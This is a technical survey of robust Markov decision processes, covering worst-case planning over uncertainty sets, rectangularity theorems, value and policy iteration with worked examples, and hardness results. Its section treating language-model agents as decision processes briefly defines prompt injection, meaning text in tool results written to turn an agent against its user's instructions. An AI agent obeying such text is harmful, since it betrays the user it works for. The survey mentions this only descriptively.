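# Robust Markov decision processes and their limits for agents whose model of the environment is wrong

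## Planning when the model of the environment may be wrong

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choosing a sequence of actions, each of which affects both the immediate reward and the next situation. Operations researchers developed it in the late 1940s and the 1950s, often with inventories in mind, and it now underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Computing a plan for an ordinary MDP requires the exact probability of every consequence of every action. In a robust MDP, the planner instead specifies a set of environments, any of which might be the real one, and looks for the plan whose worst result across the set is best.

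### A driver, a depot and two roads

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. One can read it as a driver repeatedly leaving a depot by one of two roads. The three states are the depot, a clear road and a jammed road. The choice between two actions, north and south, matters only at the depot. North leads to the clear road with probability p and to the jammed road with probability 1 − p; south swaps these probabilities. The clear road gives a reward of 1, the jammed road gives 0, and both lead back to the depot.

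The full table of such probabilities, with one distribution over next states for each state and action, is the transition kernel. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption built into it: the next state depends only on the current state and action, and what happened earlier makes no difference. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ to the power t. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it looks only at the current state and history-dependent if it may use everything observed so far. The value function v lists, for each state, the discounted reward that a policy earns on average from there. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

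v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ]

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and r is the reward for that move. The value of a state is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, when the agent takes the best action. Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution, and that a policy which picks a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state. In principle, the solution is easy to find by starting from any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

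Take p = 0.6 and γ = 0.9. If the driver always goes north, the value d of the depot satisfies d = 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.9d), which gives about 2.84. Always going south gives 1.89, so the driver should go north every time.

### What a small error can cost

Suppose now that 0.6 was only an estimate and the true probability is 0.4. The driver who always goes north earns 1.89, while going south would have earned 2.84. The plan was optimal for the estimated model, but it loses a third of the attainable value.

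Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how bad this can get. They assume that every estimated distribution lies within k of the true one in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event), and that each reward lies between 0 and some maximum R. A policy planned on the estimates then loses, compared with the truly optimal one, at most

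2Rγk / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − k)) ].

With k = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.65R, where no policy could earn more than 10R in total. With the same one per cent error and γ = 0.99, it is about 99.5R out of a possible 100R, so it rules out almost nothing. The bound grows with the horizon because errors accumulate at every step. It is only an upper limit, and the loss will be smaller in most problems. However, for a fixed number of undiscounted steps, Mastin and Jaillet construct a problem that reaches their bound exactly, with one decision between a high-reward path and one with almost no reward. They note that similar constructions exist with discounting.

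Model errors are also likely to make the chosen policy look better than it is, because planning picks the policy with the highest estimated value, which favours policies whose values are overestimated. Decision theorists call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi (2024) argue in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that it is worse in sequential problems because the skewed belief persists through the whole planning period.

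### The robust objective and its guarantee

Write R(π, P) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when the kernel is P, and U for the uncertainty set, meaning all the kernels that the planner treats as possible. The robust problem is

max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P).

Researchers usually describe this as a game. The planner commits to a policy, and then an imagined opponent called nature picks the kernel in U that gives that policy the lowest return. That return is the policy's robust value. In practice, U is often a ball of some radius around a best estimate, called the nominal model.

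Suppose the driver's nominal model is p = 0.6 and the radius is 0.2, so that p may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Always going north has a robust value of 1.89, reached at p = 0.4, and always going south has a robust value of 0.95. Tossing a fair coin at the depot each time earns 2.37 whatever p is. No policy has a higher worst-case value, because the set includes p = 0.5, where the two roads are equally good and every policy earns 2.37. If the estimate of 0.6 was right, however, the coin-tossing driver earns 0.47 less than one who always goes north. The literature calls this kind of loss conservatism.

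Let z be the largest robust value and π a policy that attains it. Since z is the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U, R(π, P) ≥ z for every P in U. This guarantees that *if the true kernel is in U, the policy earns at least z in expectation*. The hard parts of robust MDPs are computing π and choosing U.

The floor z applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can fall below it. It also assumes that the reward function is correct and that the true p lies in the uncertainty set. If the driver had chosen a radius of 0.05, the set would run from 0.55 to 0.65, the robust policy would be to go north, and the floor would be 2.61. But if the true p were 0.4, the driver would earn only 1.89 on average.

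If the planner builds U from random data, U contains the true kernel only with some probability. The policy's true return is then at least its worst-case return over U with at least that probability, a result Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. A larger U is more likely to contain the true kernel, but the worst-case return over it is the same or lower.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, ran an early test on randomly generated stopping problems, where at each step the agent either stops and collects a reward or pays to continue. He estimated the transition probabilities from a simulated run, built uncertainty sets at confidence levels up to 95 per cent, and compared robust with ordinary policies. At the highest level, the robust policy's value was about 15 per cent lower than the ordinary policy's under the nominal model, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half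 times as high. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary. He also measured the worst case over the same sets for which he had optimised the robust policy, so that policy was bound to do better there, and only the size of its advantage is informative.

### Three ways for a model to be wrong

The guarantee is the same whatever the reason for doubting the model, but the chance of meeting its condition is not.

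The theory works best when the model is wrong because there is too little data. A driver who found the north road clear on 6 of 10 trips can place p, the probability that it is clear, only between roughly 0.3 and 0.8 at 95 per cent confidence; 600 clear trips out of 1,000 narrow this to between 0.57 and 0.63. Statistical methods give the radius of the uncertainty set, which shrinks with more observations. The problem also arises in environments that no one would think of as unknown. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, gives the example of software verification, where a system may have too many states for anyone to build its full model, so engineers estimate probabilities from samples instead.

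Environments also change. Once roadworks begin, even a thousand careful observations from last year may not describe current conditions. To account for such changes, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, distinguish two versions of the problem. In the stationary version, a single kernel from the uncertainty set applies at every step. In the time-varying version, the kernel may change at every step but must stay within the set. A worst-case guarantee computed for the time-varying version also holds for the stationary one, and it holds under drift as long as the probabilities stay within the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui concede that estimating a meaningful set for time-varying probabilities is difficult, so they build theirs as if the probabilities were fixed and then solve the time-varying problem as a cautious approximation.

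The most serious errors involve possibilities the planner never considered. Suppose the north road crosses a bridge that can collapse. No kernel over the states depot, clear road and jam includes a collapse, and enlarging the radius only allows different probabilities over the same three states. Or suppose traffic depends on which road the driver took last time. Then no kernel over these states is correct, because the Markov assumption fails. Statisticians use the term misspecification for cases like these, where the truth lies outside everything the planner considers possible. The robust guarantee no longer applies, and any results that can still be proved require a different kind of theory.

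### From Satia and Lave to confidence regions

Work on uncertain transition probabilities is nearly as old as MDPs. Silver wrote his MIT doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), on the subject. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, gave algorithms for planning against the worst case, along with a Bayesian treatment. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the set of possible probabilities by linear inequalities. Iyengar (2005) objected that this early work did not explain where the set should come from, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times the effort of solving the ordinary one. He and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes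 with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, took their sets from statistical confidence regions. They showed that robust planning then takes little more computation than ordinary planning, provided that the set is rectangular, which roughly means that the probabilities chosen for one part of the model do not restrict those chosen for another. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, made the link to data explicit. According to their 2010 working paper of the same title, they start from a recorded history of the process, derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β, and compute a policy that reaches its worst-case value with at least that confidence.

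### Language model agents as decision processes

All of this theory assumes that the planner has an explicit kernel, which many current agents lack. A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. It reads text, writes an action, reads the result, and repeats this for many steps. Researchers routinely describe such agents as MDPs, or more often as partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives observations but cannot see the true state. They differ considerably on which parts of the agent and its surroundings correspond to which parts of the MDP.

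The simplest case translates exactly into a Markov decision process. *LLM-First Search* (2025) gives the language model a description of the current state and a list of valid moves. The environment responds deterministically, and a reward for success or failure arrives at the end. One could write out the transition kernel of such a puzzle and apply the theory directly.

Papers disagree about what counts as the state for an agent working on a website or in a company's files. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) defines it as the true condition of the environment, which the agent cannot see. *Agent Lightning* (2025) likewise separates the full state from the part that the model receives as input. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) has the agent decide based on its current observation and the interaction history, while *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) defines the state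 as whatever text is in the model's context window. *ComplexMCP* (2026) uses the agent's own internal state. Taking the whole history as the state makes the process Markov almost by definition. But because the history keeps growing, no state occurs twice in a run, so the agent cannot count how often an action taken in a given state led to each outcome, as the driver did.

Actions cause less trouble, and the differences between papers are mostly bookkeeping. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* counts one complete model output, including reasoning and tool calls, as an action. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) separates the reasoning from the part that the environment executes. *DORA Explorer* (2026) translates the text into an executable command and marks it invalid if the translation fails.

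Transitions are how the tools and the world respond to the agent's actions. In an example from the hallucination survey, a command to turn off the lights works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing, because of network delays or system errors. Outside such examples the probabilities are "usually unknown", as *Agent Lightning* puts it, and probably no one could list them for the open web. Some of what the agent gets back is also text that other people wrote, which may include prompt injection, text intended to turn the agent against its user's instructions.

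The boundary between agent and environment is not settled. A layer of software between the model and its tools manages the context, routes tool calls and hands work to other agents. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* treats this layer as part of the environment, while *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats it as part of the policy. The choice matters because an uncertainty set covers only the environment. A robust policy might withstand a faulty update to this software if the layer is part of the environment, since the update then changes the transition kernel. If the layer is part of the policy, the update changes the policy itself, which the robustness guarantee does not cover.

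A floor on expected reward means little until someone specifies the reward. Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning supply a numerical reward, but an agent working for a user has a request in ordinary language. The formal definition in *GABench* (2026) accordingly includes a space of instructions but no reward.

What an LLM agent has learned about the consequences of its actions is stored in its weights as an implicit environment model, with no nominal transition kernel to inspect and no radius to set. The guarantee of robust planning depends on the true kernel being in the uncertainty set, and the agent has no such set. Either someone has to build one around the agent from outside, or training has to have produced the same caution in some other way. Can the guarantee hold for the agent in either case, and if so, how much of it remains?

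## Theorems that make worst-case planning tractable

Planning with an uncertainty set means finding the policy with the best worst case over that set. In an ordinary MDP, dynamic programming uses the Bellman equation to split the search into one small problem per state, then solves it by repeated substitution. The same method works for robust MDPs when the uncertainty set is rectangular. For other sets, it still converges but can converge to the wrong value.

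### Two kinds of rectangular set

An uncertainty set U is sa-rectangular if nature chooses the transition distribution for each state-action pair independently. Each state s and action a has its own set U(s, a) of distributions over next states, and U consists of all kernels whose distribution at every (s, a) lies in U(s, a). The usual example is a ball around each estimated distribution, with a separate radius for each state and action.

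U is s-rectangular if nature chooses independently across states, though its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Each state s has a set U(s), where each member gives one distribution for every action, and U contains every combination of one member per state. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the converse does not hold.

Grand-Clément gives a practical test for s-rectangularity. The set U is s-rectangular exactly when, for any two kernels in U, every kernel formed by copying the transitions at each state from either of the two also lies in U. The test for sa-rectangularity is the same, except that the choice between the two kernels is made separately for each state-action pair.

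The driver's set, with p between 0.4 and 0.8, is s-rectangular because only the depot has uncertain transitions. It is not sa-rectangular, because the same p determines the probabilities for both roads. One kernel in the set gives north 0.4 and south 0.6, and another gives north 0.8 and south 0.2, but none gives north 0.4 and south 0.2.

This link is why tossing a coin worked so well for the driver. Whatever nature takes from one road, it must give to the other. If nature could set the two roads separately, the coin's guarantee would drop from 2.37 to 1.42, and the best plan would be to go north every time.

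### Why nature can choose state by state

Suppose the planner has committed to a stationary policy π, and nature chooses the kernel in U that gives π the lowest return. The same kernel applies at every step, so choosing transition probabilities that hurt the planner in one state might force nature to choose ones that help in another, unless U is s-rectangular.

Grand-Clément proves it by turning nature's task into an ordinary MDP. The states stay the same. Nature's available actions at state s are the members of U(s), and its reward is the planner's expected reward with the sign reversed. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state and is optimal from every starting state. For nature, such a policy consists of one member of U(s) for each s, and because U is s-rectangular, that combination is a kernel in U. So there is one kernel that is worst for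 π from every starting state, and the worst-case values of π satisfy

v(s) = min over P(s) in U(s) of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ].

(The proof assumes that U is compact, meaning closed and bounded, so that a worst kernel exists.)

The planner's policy can choose any action in one state regardless of its choice in another. Rectangularity gives nature the same freedom, which makes the two sides of the game about equally easy to solve.

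### The robust Bellman operator

The robust Bellman operator T turns any table of values v into a new table Tv by letting both sides play one step. For an sa-rectangular set it is

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ].

For an s-rectangular set, the planner chooses a probability x(a) for each action, and nature answers with one member of U(s) that covers all the actions together:

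(Tv)(s) = max over x, min over P(s) in U(s) of Σₐ x(a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ].

The sa-rectangular version is easier to compute because the planner can find each action's worst-case value separately. These values do not depend on the planner's action probabilities x, so the planner only has to compare one number per action. When the uncertainty links the actions in a state, the planner must solve a small game at each state.

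Both versions are contractions, meaning that applying either one to two tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its original size. Let c be the largest difference between tables v and w in any state. For a fixed policy and a fixed kernel, replacing v with w changes the right-hand side by at most γc, because the probabilities average the differences and γ scales the result. If two functions never differ by more than γc, then neither do their minima or their maxima, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γc in every state. Therefore exactly one table v* satisfies Tv* = v*, and applying T repeatedly converges to v* from any starting table.

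This argument does not use rectangularity. As Grand-Clément notes, T is a contraction for every compact uncertainty set, so v* always exists and a computer can always find it. But v* is guaranteed to be the largest worst-case value that any policy can achieve only if U is sa-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex.

### Solving nature's problem for one action

Each application of T requires a minimisation over distributions, so the time robust planning takes depends on how quickly a computer can solve it. For a single state-action pair with nominal distribution p̂, let y(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′), the value to the planner of landing in s′. The minimisation finds the distribution p within the allowed distance of p̂ that makes the expected value of y as low as possible.

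When the distance is total variation with radius ρ, finding the worst distribution takes almost no calculation. Moving probability m from one next state to another uses up m of the radius and changes the expected value by m times the difference in y. Nature therefore does the most damage by moving probability from the best next state to the worst. If the best state has no probability left, nature takes from the second best, and so on, until it has moved ρ in total or all the probability is on the worst state. Suppose three next states have nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 10, 6 and 0. With a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value falls from 6.8 to 5.8. With a radius of 0.6, the worst distribution is 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected value is 1.2.

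Another common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(s′) · log( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ). It measures how much evidence against p̂ each observation provides, on average, if p is the truth. Here nature's problem has no such simple recipe, but convex duality reduces it from one unknown per next state to a single unknown λ:

min over p of Σ p(s′) · y(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ · log Σ p̂(s′) · exp(−y(s′)/λ) − λρ ].

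One can think of λ as a penalty per unit of divergence. For a given λ, the worst-case distribution is proportional to p̂(s′) · exp(−y(s′)/λ), which shifts probability from outcomes that are better for the planner to those that are worse. (At λ = 0, the bracket is defined as its limit, the lowest y among outcomes with positive nominal probability.) The bracket is concave in λ, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the maximum. Algorithms for this case go back to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui.

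KL divergence and total variation treat unseen outcomes differently. The KL divergence is infinite if p gives any weight to an outcome for which p̂ is zero, so a KL ball around observed frequencies rules out every unseen outcome, however large its radius. A total-variation ball allows unseen outcomes, as long as they are among the states of the model. For a planner whose records happen to contain no accidents, the choice of distance probably matters more than the exact radius.

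### A machine that can break

A machine is either working or broken, and the discount factor is 0.9. In each period, the owner of a working machine chooses between two actions. The risky action yields a reward of 1 and keeps the machine working with probability 0.95. The safe action yields a reward of 0.6 and never breaks the machine. A broken machine stays broken and yields no reward.

If the owner always takes the risky action, the value w of a working machine satisfies w = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95w, so w is about 6.90. Always taking the safe action gives 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.00. Under the nominal model, the owner should therefore take the risky action.

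Now put a total-variation ball of radius 0.05 around the risky action's distribution. Nature moves 0.05 of probability from "working" to "broken", the equation becomes w = 1 + 0.9 × 0.90w, and the value falls to 5.26. The safe action is still worth 6.00, so the robust choice is to play safe. If 0.95 was right all along, this caution costs the owner 0.90. The choice flips at quite a small radius: at 0.024, the two actions are already equal. (A KL ball of radius 0.021 also lets nature lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, and it leads to the same decision.)

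**Robust value iteration** finds this answer by applying T repeatedly, starting from any table of values. Each round solves nature's problem for every state and action using the current table, then records the value of the best action in each state as that state's new value. For the machine, each round replaces w with the larger of 1 + 0.81w (risky) and 0.6 + 0.9w (safe).

Starting from zero, the values run 1, 1.81, 2.47, 3.00 and so on. The risky action has the higher value for the first nine rounds because the values after t rounds are those of a problem that lasts only t periods, and a breakdown near the end forfeits little reward. In the tenth round the safe action overtakes it, by 4.626 to 4.623, and stays ahead from then on.

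Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, which also gives a stopping rule. Once another round would change no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the table is within ε of v*. For ε = 0.01, the machine example meets this condition after 57 rounds, and Grand-Clément's general bound guarantees it within 70. A policy that picks the best actions according to this table loses at most 2εγ / (1 − γ) compared with the optimal one. This bound is 0.18 in the example, although the policy there is exactly optimal.

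*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the same convergence rate for ordinary value iteration, so the extra computation in robust value iteration comes from finding the worst-case model in each iteration.

**Robust policy iteration** starts from any policy, computes its worst-case value in every state, and then switches to the action (or mixture of actions) that looks best given those values. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. Suppose the owner starts by always taking the risky action, which has a worst-case value of 5.26. Playing safe for one period first would give 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.34, so the owner switches. Always playing safe is worth 6.00, and taking the risky action for one period first would give 1 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.86, so the owner stays with the safe action and the algorithm ends.

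Policy iteration took two evaluations instead of 57 rounds, but each evaluation requires solving a full MDP in which nature is the decision-maker. Grand-Clément therefore expects policy iteration to need much more computation than value iteration, at least without further refinements.

The theorems guarantee the best policy for the uncertainty set that the planner specifies, and a different set can reverse the decision. So far, the example has assumed that the safe action always keeps the machine working. If the safe action also has a total-variation ball of radius 0.05, nature can break the machine with probability 0.05 even when the owner plays safe. The safe action is then worth only 4.14, and the risky one, at 5.26, is the robust choice again. A KL ball of any radius would leave the safe action at 6.00, because its nominal probability of a breakdown is zero.

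### Which policies are enough

A policy can use the entire history and randomise at every step, but for rectangular sets, much simpler policies achieve the best worst-case performance.

If the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, there is always an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so it takes one fixed action in each state. Each action's worst-case value doesn't depend on what the planner does, so a mixture of actions is worth a weighted average of those values, which can't exceed the highest of them. The result holds even if the sets U(s, a) are not convex.

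If the set is s-rectangular and convex, a stationary policy is still enough, but it may have to randomise. Suppose the machine's owner thinks the errors in the two breakdown estimates add up to at most 0.05. If the owner always takes the risky action, the whole error falls on that action's estimate in the worst case, and the owner is guaranteed 5.26. Always playing safe guarantees 4.14. Tossing a fair coin in every period to choose the action guarantees 5.52, because an error in either estimate then does only half as much damage.

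Why is there nothing to gain from remembering the past? Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact, convex and s-rectangular set, it makes no difference whether the planner or nature has to commit first:

max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P) = min over P in U of max over π of R(π, P).

So there is a policy π* and a kernel P* that are best replies to each other. Any other policy, including one that learns from experience, has a worst-case return no higher than its return under P*. That return is at most the robust value, because π* is optimal in the ordinary MDP with kernel P*. For the driver, P* is the kernel with p = 0.5, under which there is nothing useful to learn.

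This argument requires the uncertainty set to be convex. Suppose the driver knows that p is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, so one road is always clear and the other always jammed. The driver can toss a coin for the first trip, see which road is clear, and take it every time afterwards. This guarantees 4.29, whereas the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37. The set is s-rectangular but not convex, because it excludes the values between 0 and 1, where P* would lie. Balls based on a norm or a KL divergence are convex.

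Grand-Clément also shows that, in each state, an optimal policy needs to randomise over at most one more action than the set U(s) has dimensions. The driver's set has one dimension, the unknown p, so two actions would be enough even if twenty roads led out of the depot. The optimal probabilities can be irrational, in which case an algorithm can only approximate them, but this makes no difference in practice. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of ½, the optimal policy takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

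### Faster algorithms for linked actions

Linked actions make a planner less cautious, but they also make each round of value iteration harder, because the planner must solve a game for every state. General-purpose optimisation software can solve these games, but its running time grows quickly with the size of the problem. Until recently, this was a good reason to prefer sa-rectangular sets.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) removes most of this disadvantage for sets with a shared budget, where the distances from the nominal distributions, summed over a state's actions, may not exceed a limit κ. Its method replaces the game with a search that halves the range of possible values at each step by testing whether nature can lower the state's value to some number β. Nature must lower the value of every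 action to β or below, since otherwise the planner would choose an action that stayed above it. For each action separately, the algorithm computes the smallest deviation from the nominal distribution that achieves this. If these deviations add up to at most κ, nature can reach β and the algorithm tries a lower number; otherwise it tries a higher one.

The machine with a shared budget of 0.05 illustrates this. If the current value of a working machine is 5.52, lowering the risky action's value to 5.52 requires a deviation of 0.040 and lowering the safe action's value to 5.52 requires 0.010, which together use the whole budget. Lowering both to 5.40 would require 0.064 and 0.033, almost twice the budget.

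The table gives the time for one round over all states, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. It leaves out constant factors and logarithmic terms that depend on the required precision.

| Distance from the nominal distribution | Time per round | Slowdown compared with an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | A · S² | – |
| Weighted 1-norm | A · S² · log S | log S |
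| KL divergence | A · S² · log A | log A |
| Burg entropy | A · S² · log A | log A |
| Weighted 2-norm | A · S³ | S |

The 1-norm adds up the absolute differences in probability and, with equal weights, is proportional to total variation. The 2-norm uses squared differences, and the Burg entropy is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. For the weighted 1-norm, the new algorithm is faster by a factor of S than the best earlier method, which took time proportional to A · S³ · log S. Ho and colleagues estimate that general interior-point methods take time proportional to A³ · S³ in practice. With 10 actions and 1,000 states, that is about a trillion operations per round, compared with roughly a hundred million for the 1-norm algorithm, ignoring constants. In tests on synthetic problems and standard benchmarks, their algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than commercial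 solvers.

Computing time is therefore no longer a strong argument against s-rectangular sets of this kind. But all of these algorithms assume that the computer can go through a complete list of states in every round. An LLM agent whose state is its whole text history has no such list, so the run times above are of little use for it.

### Why the set has to be rectangular

Errors in a model often have a common cause. One storm slows every road in a region, and one network outage disables every tool that an LLM agent uses. A rectangular set cannot express this dependence, so its worst-case kernel can combine a storm in each state where a storm would hurt the planner with calm weather in each state where calm would hurt. Linking the errors across states would fix this, but dynamic programming generally doesn't work with the resulting set.

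The robust Bellman operator can be too pessimistic when one unknown parameter affects several states. For example, a bridge has one reversible lane that is open inbound with probability p and outbound with probability 1 − p, where p could be anything from 0 to 1. A driver makes a single trip, equally likely to be inbound or outbound, and earns 1 if the lane is open in that direction and 0 if it is closed. The expected reward is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. But the robust Bellman operator minimises separately in each state, using p = 0 for the inbound trip and p = 1 for the outbound trip. It therefore gives both trips a value of zero, although no single kernel in the set does so.

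Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study how to compute the worst-case value of a given stationary policy. They prove that a convex, compact uncertainty set must be s-rectangular if dynamic programming is to give the right value for every policy, reward function, discount factor and starting distribution. Grand-Clément's notes extend the result to finding the best policy and to sets that are not convex. In that version, the convex hull of the set (the set together with all averages of its members) must be s-rectangular, and nature may choose any kernel in the hull.

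The proofs depend on a condition that Grand-Clément, Si and Wang call simultaneous solvability. Given an arbitrary number C(s, a, s′) for every transition, a kernel P gives each state s the total Σₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · C(s, a, s′). The set U is simultaneously solvable if, for every choice of C, some kernel in U minimizes the totals of all states at once. The lane fails this test because the inbound total is smallest at p = 0 and the outbound total at p = 1.

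The argument then has three steps.

1. *If dynamic programming always works, U is simultaneously solvable.* Use the numbers C as rewards, set the discount factor to 0, let every starting state be equally likely, and let the policy choose all actions with equal probability. Dynamic programming minimises each state's total separately and averages the results. The true worst case comes from one kernel for all states. If the two answers agree, that kernel's totals have the same average as the separate minima. No total can be below its own minimum, so each of them must be equal to it.
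2. *If U is simultaneously solvable and convex, it is s-rectangular.* Suppose it were not. Then there would be some kernel Q outside U whose transitions in each state, taken alone, do occur in some member of U. Because U is convex and closed, one can choose the numbers C so that the sum of all the totals is strictly lower for Q than for any kernel in U. But by simultaneous solvability, some kernel in U has the smallest possible total in every state, so its sum is no higher than that of Q. This is a contradiction.
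3. *If U is convex and s-rectangular, dynamic programming works.* This is the result about nature's state-by-state choice, together with the theorem that v* is the best worst-case value.

The convex hull appears in the general theorem because simultaneous solvability involves only minimising linear functions, which always reach their minimum at an extreme point of the set. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example with two unknown probabilities, where the set consists of the four corners of a square and its centre. This set is not rectangular, since it contains the centre but not the midpoints of the sides. Dynamic programming still evaluates every stationary policy correctly, because the centre is never the only minimiser.

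A similar theorem holds for sa-rectangular sets and the version of the operator that restricts the planner to deterministic actions. Grand-Clément also proves that rectangularity is necessary to guarantee that, for all rewards and discount factors, a single policy is optimal for every starting distribution. In problems with at least two states and two actions, a convex, compact set guarantees such a policy only if the set is s-rectangular. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set's convex hull must be sa-rectangular.

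These theorems require dynamic programming to work for *every* reward function, a condition that a planner might try to relax. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, not the next state, dynamic programming also works for some non-rectangular sets, including r-rectangular ones, in which a few common factors drive all the transitions. However, Grand-Clément and colleagues show that planning over such a set in this case gives the same worst-case values as planning over a suitable rectangular set. The planner can describe the uncertainty more realistically, but the guaranteed value is no higher.

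A planner can also run robust value iteration on a non-rectangular set U anyway. The s-rectangular operator uses only the range of transitions possible in each state and ignores any links between states. It therefore computes the worst case over the rectangular extension, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains U. Since the extension includes every kernel in U, the result is still a valid lower bound for the true environment, though it may be much lower than necessary. For the lane, it is 0 instead of ½. Computing the higher value requires a method other than dynamic programming. Grand-Clément and colleagues do not rule out such methods, and they mention approximation methods and algorithms for sets with a special structure.

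## Hardness theorems for general uncertainty sets

The reversible lane has a worst case of ½, but dynamic programming can guarantee only 0. To guarantee ½, a planner has to search the set of kernels as a whole, because the worst-case kernel can no longer be chosen separately for each state. This search takes one line of algebra for the lane but is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets.

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so any exact method for such a problem probably takes impractically long on some large inputs.

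### Evaluating a single policy

Grand-Clément, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, shows that it can be NP-hard to find the worst-case return of one fixed policy, even if the uncertainty set is convex. The difficulty therefore does not come from having many policies to compare. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether, given some towns and one-way roads between them, there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

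Each of the n towns is a state with only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The agent starts in its home town and earns 1 for every period it spends there and 0 elsewhere. Nature chooses the transition probabilities, which may be positive only where a road exists. The probabilities out of each town sum to 1, as always, but the probabilities *into* each town must also sum to 1. This last condition makes the set non-rectangular, since nature can raise the probability of entering a town from one neighbour only by lowering the probability of entering it from others.

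Nature wants to keep the agent away from home. Let τ be the number of periods until the agent's next return. Every return starts the process afresh, so the discounted return is

R = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

The rest of the proof shows how low nature can push this number.

1. Because the inflows sum to 1, the agent spends equal time, in the long run, in all the towns it can reach. The average of τ is therefore at most n.
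2. Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ, its average is at least γ raised to the average of τ, and so at least γ^n. Every kernel in the set therefore gives R ≥ 1 / (1 − γ^n).
3. If a round trip through all the towns exists, nature can send the agent along it. Then τ always equals n, and R equals the bound.
4. Conversely, R can equal the bound only if τ is certain to be n. By a theorem of Birkhoff, every kernel in the set is an average of deterministic ones, each of which sends every town to a different successor. If one of these led the agent home in fewer than n steps, an early return would have positive probability. So each of them must be a complete round trip.

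The worst-case return is therefore 1 / (1 − γ^n) exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For example, suppose four towns A, B, C and D lie in a row, with roads in both directions between neighbours. Only one kernel satisfies nature's constraints, and it sends the agent back and forth between A and B. With A as home and γ = 0.9, the return is 5.26. Adding a road from D to A creates a round trip through all four towns, and the worst-case return falls to 2.91. Checking whether a round trip exists is easy with four towns, but no known algorithm does it quickly on every large map.

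The construction relies on differences in return so small that a planner might reasonably ignore them. With 100 towns, a round trip through all of them gives a return of 1.0000266, while a loop through 99 gives 1.0000295. However, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that evaluation is *strongly* NP-hard for sets defined by linear inequalities, meaning that it stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, conclude that unless P = NP, no approximation algorithm runs in time polynomial in both the input size and the number of correct digits. At best, they hope for a running time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the error, so each additional digit multiplies the work by a power of ten.

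### Two candidate kernels

If the uncertainty set contains only two kernels, evaluating a policy is easy, because one can compute its return under each and take the lower. But Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy is still NP-hard if policies may use history. An agent following such a policy can learn which kernel is the real one while it earns rewards, and the number of histories it might have to respond to grows exponentially with time. Maximising the average of the two returns is also NP-hard, so the difficulty doesn't come from optimising for the worst case.

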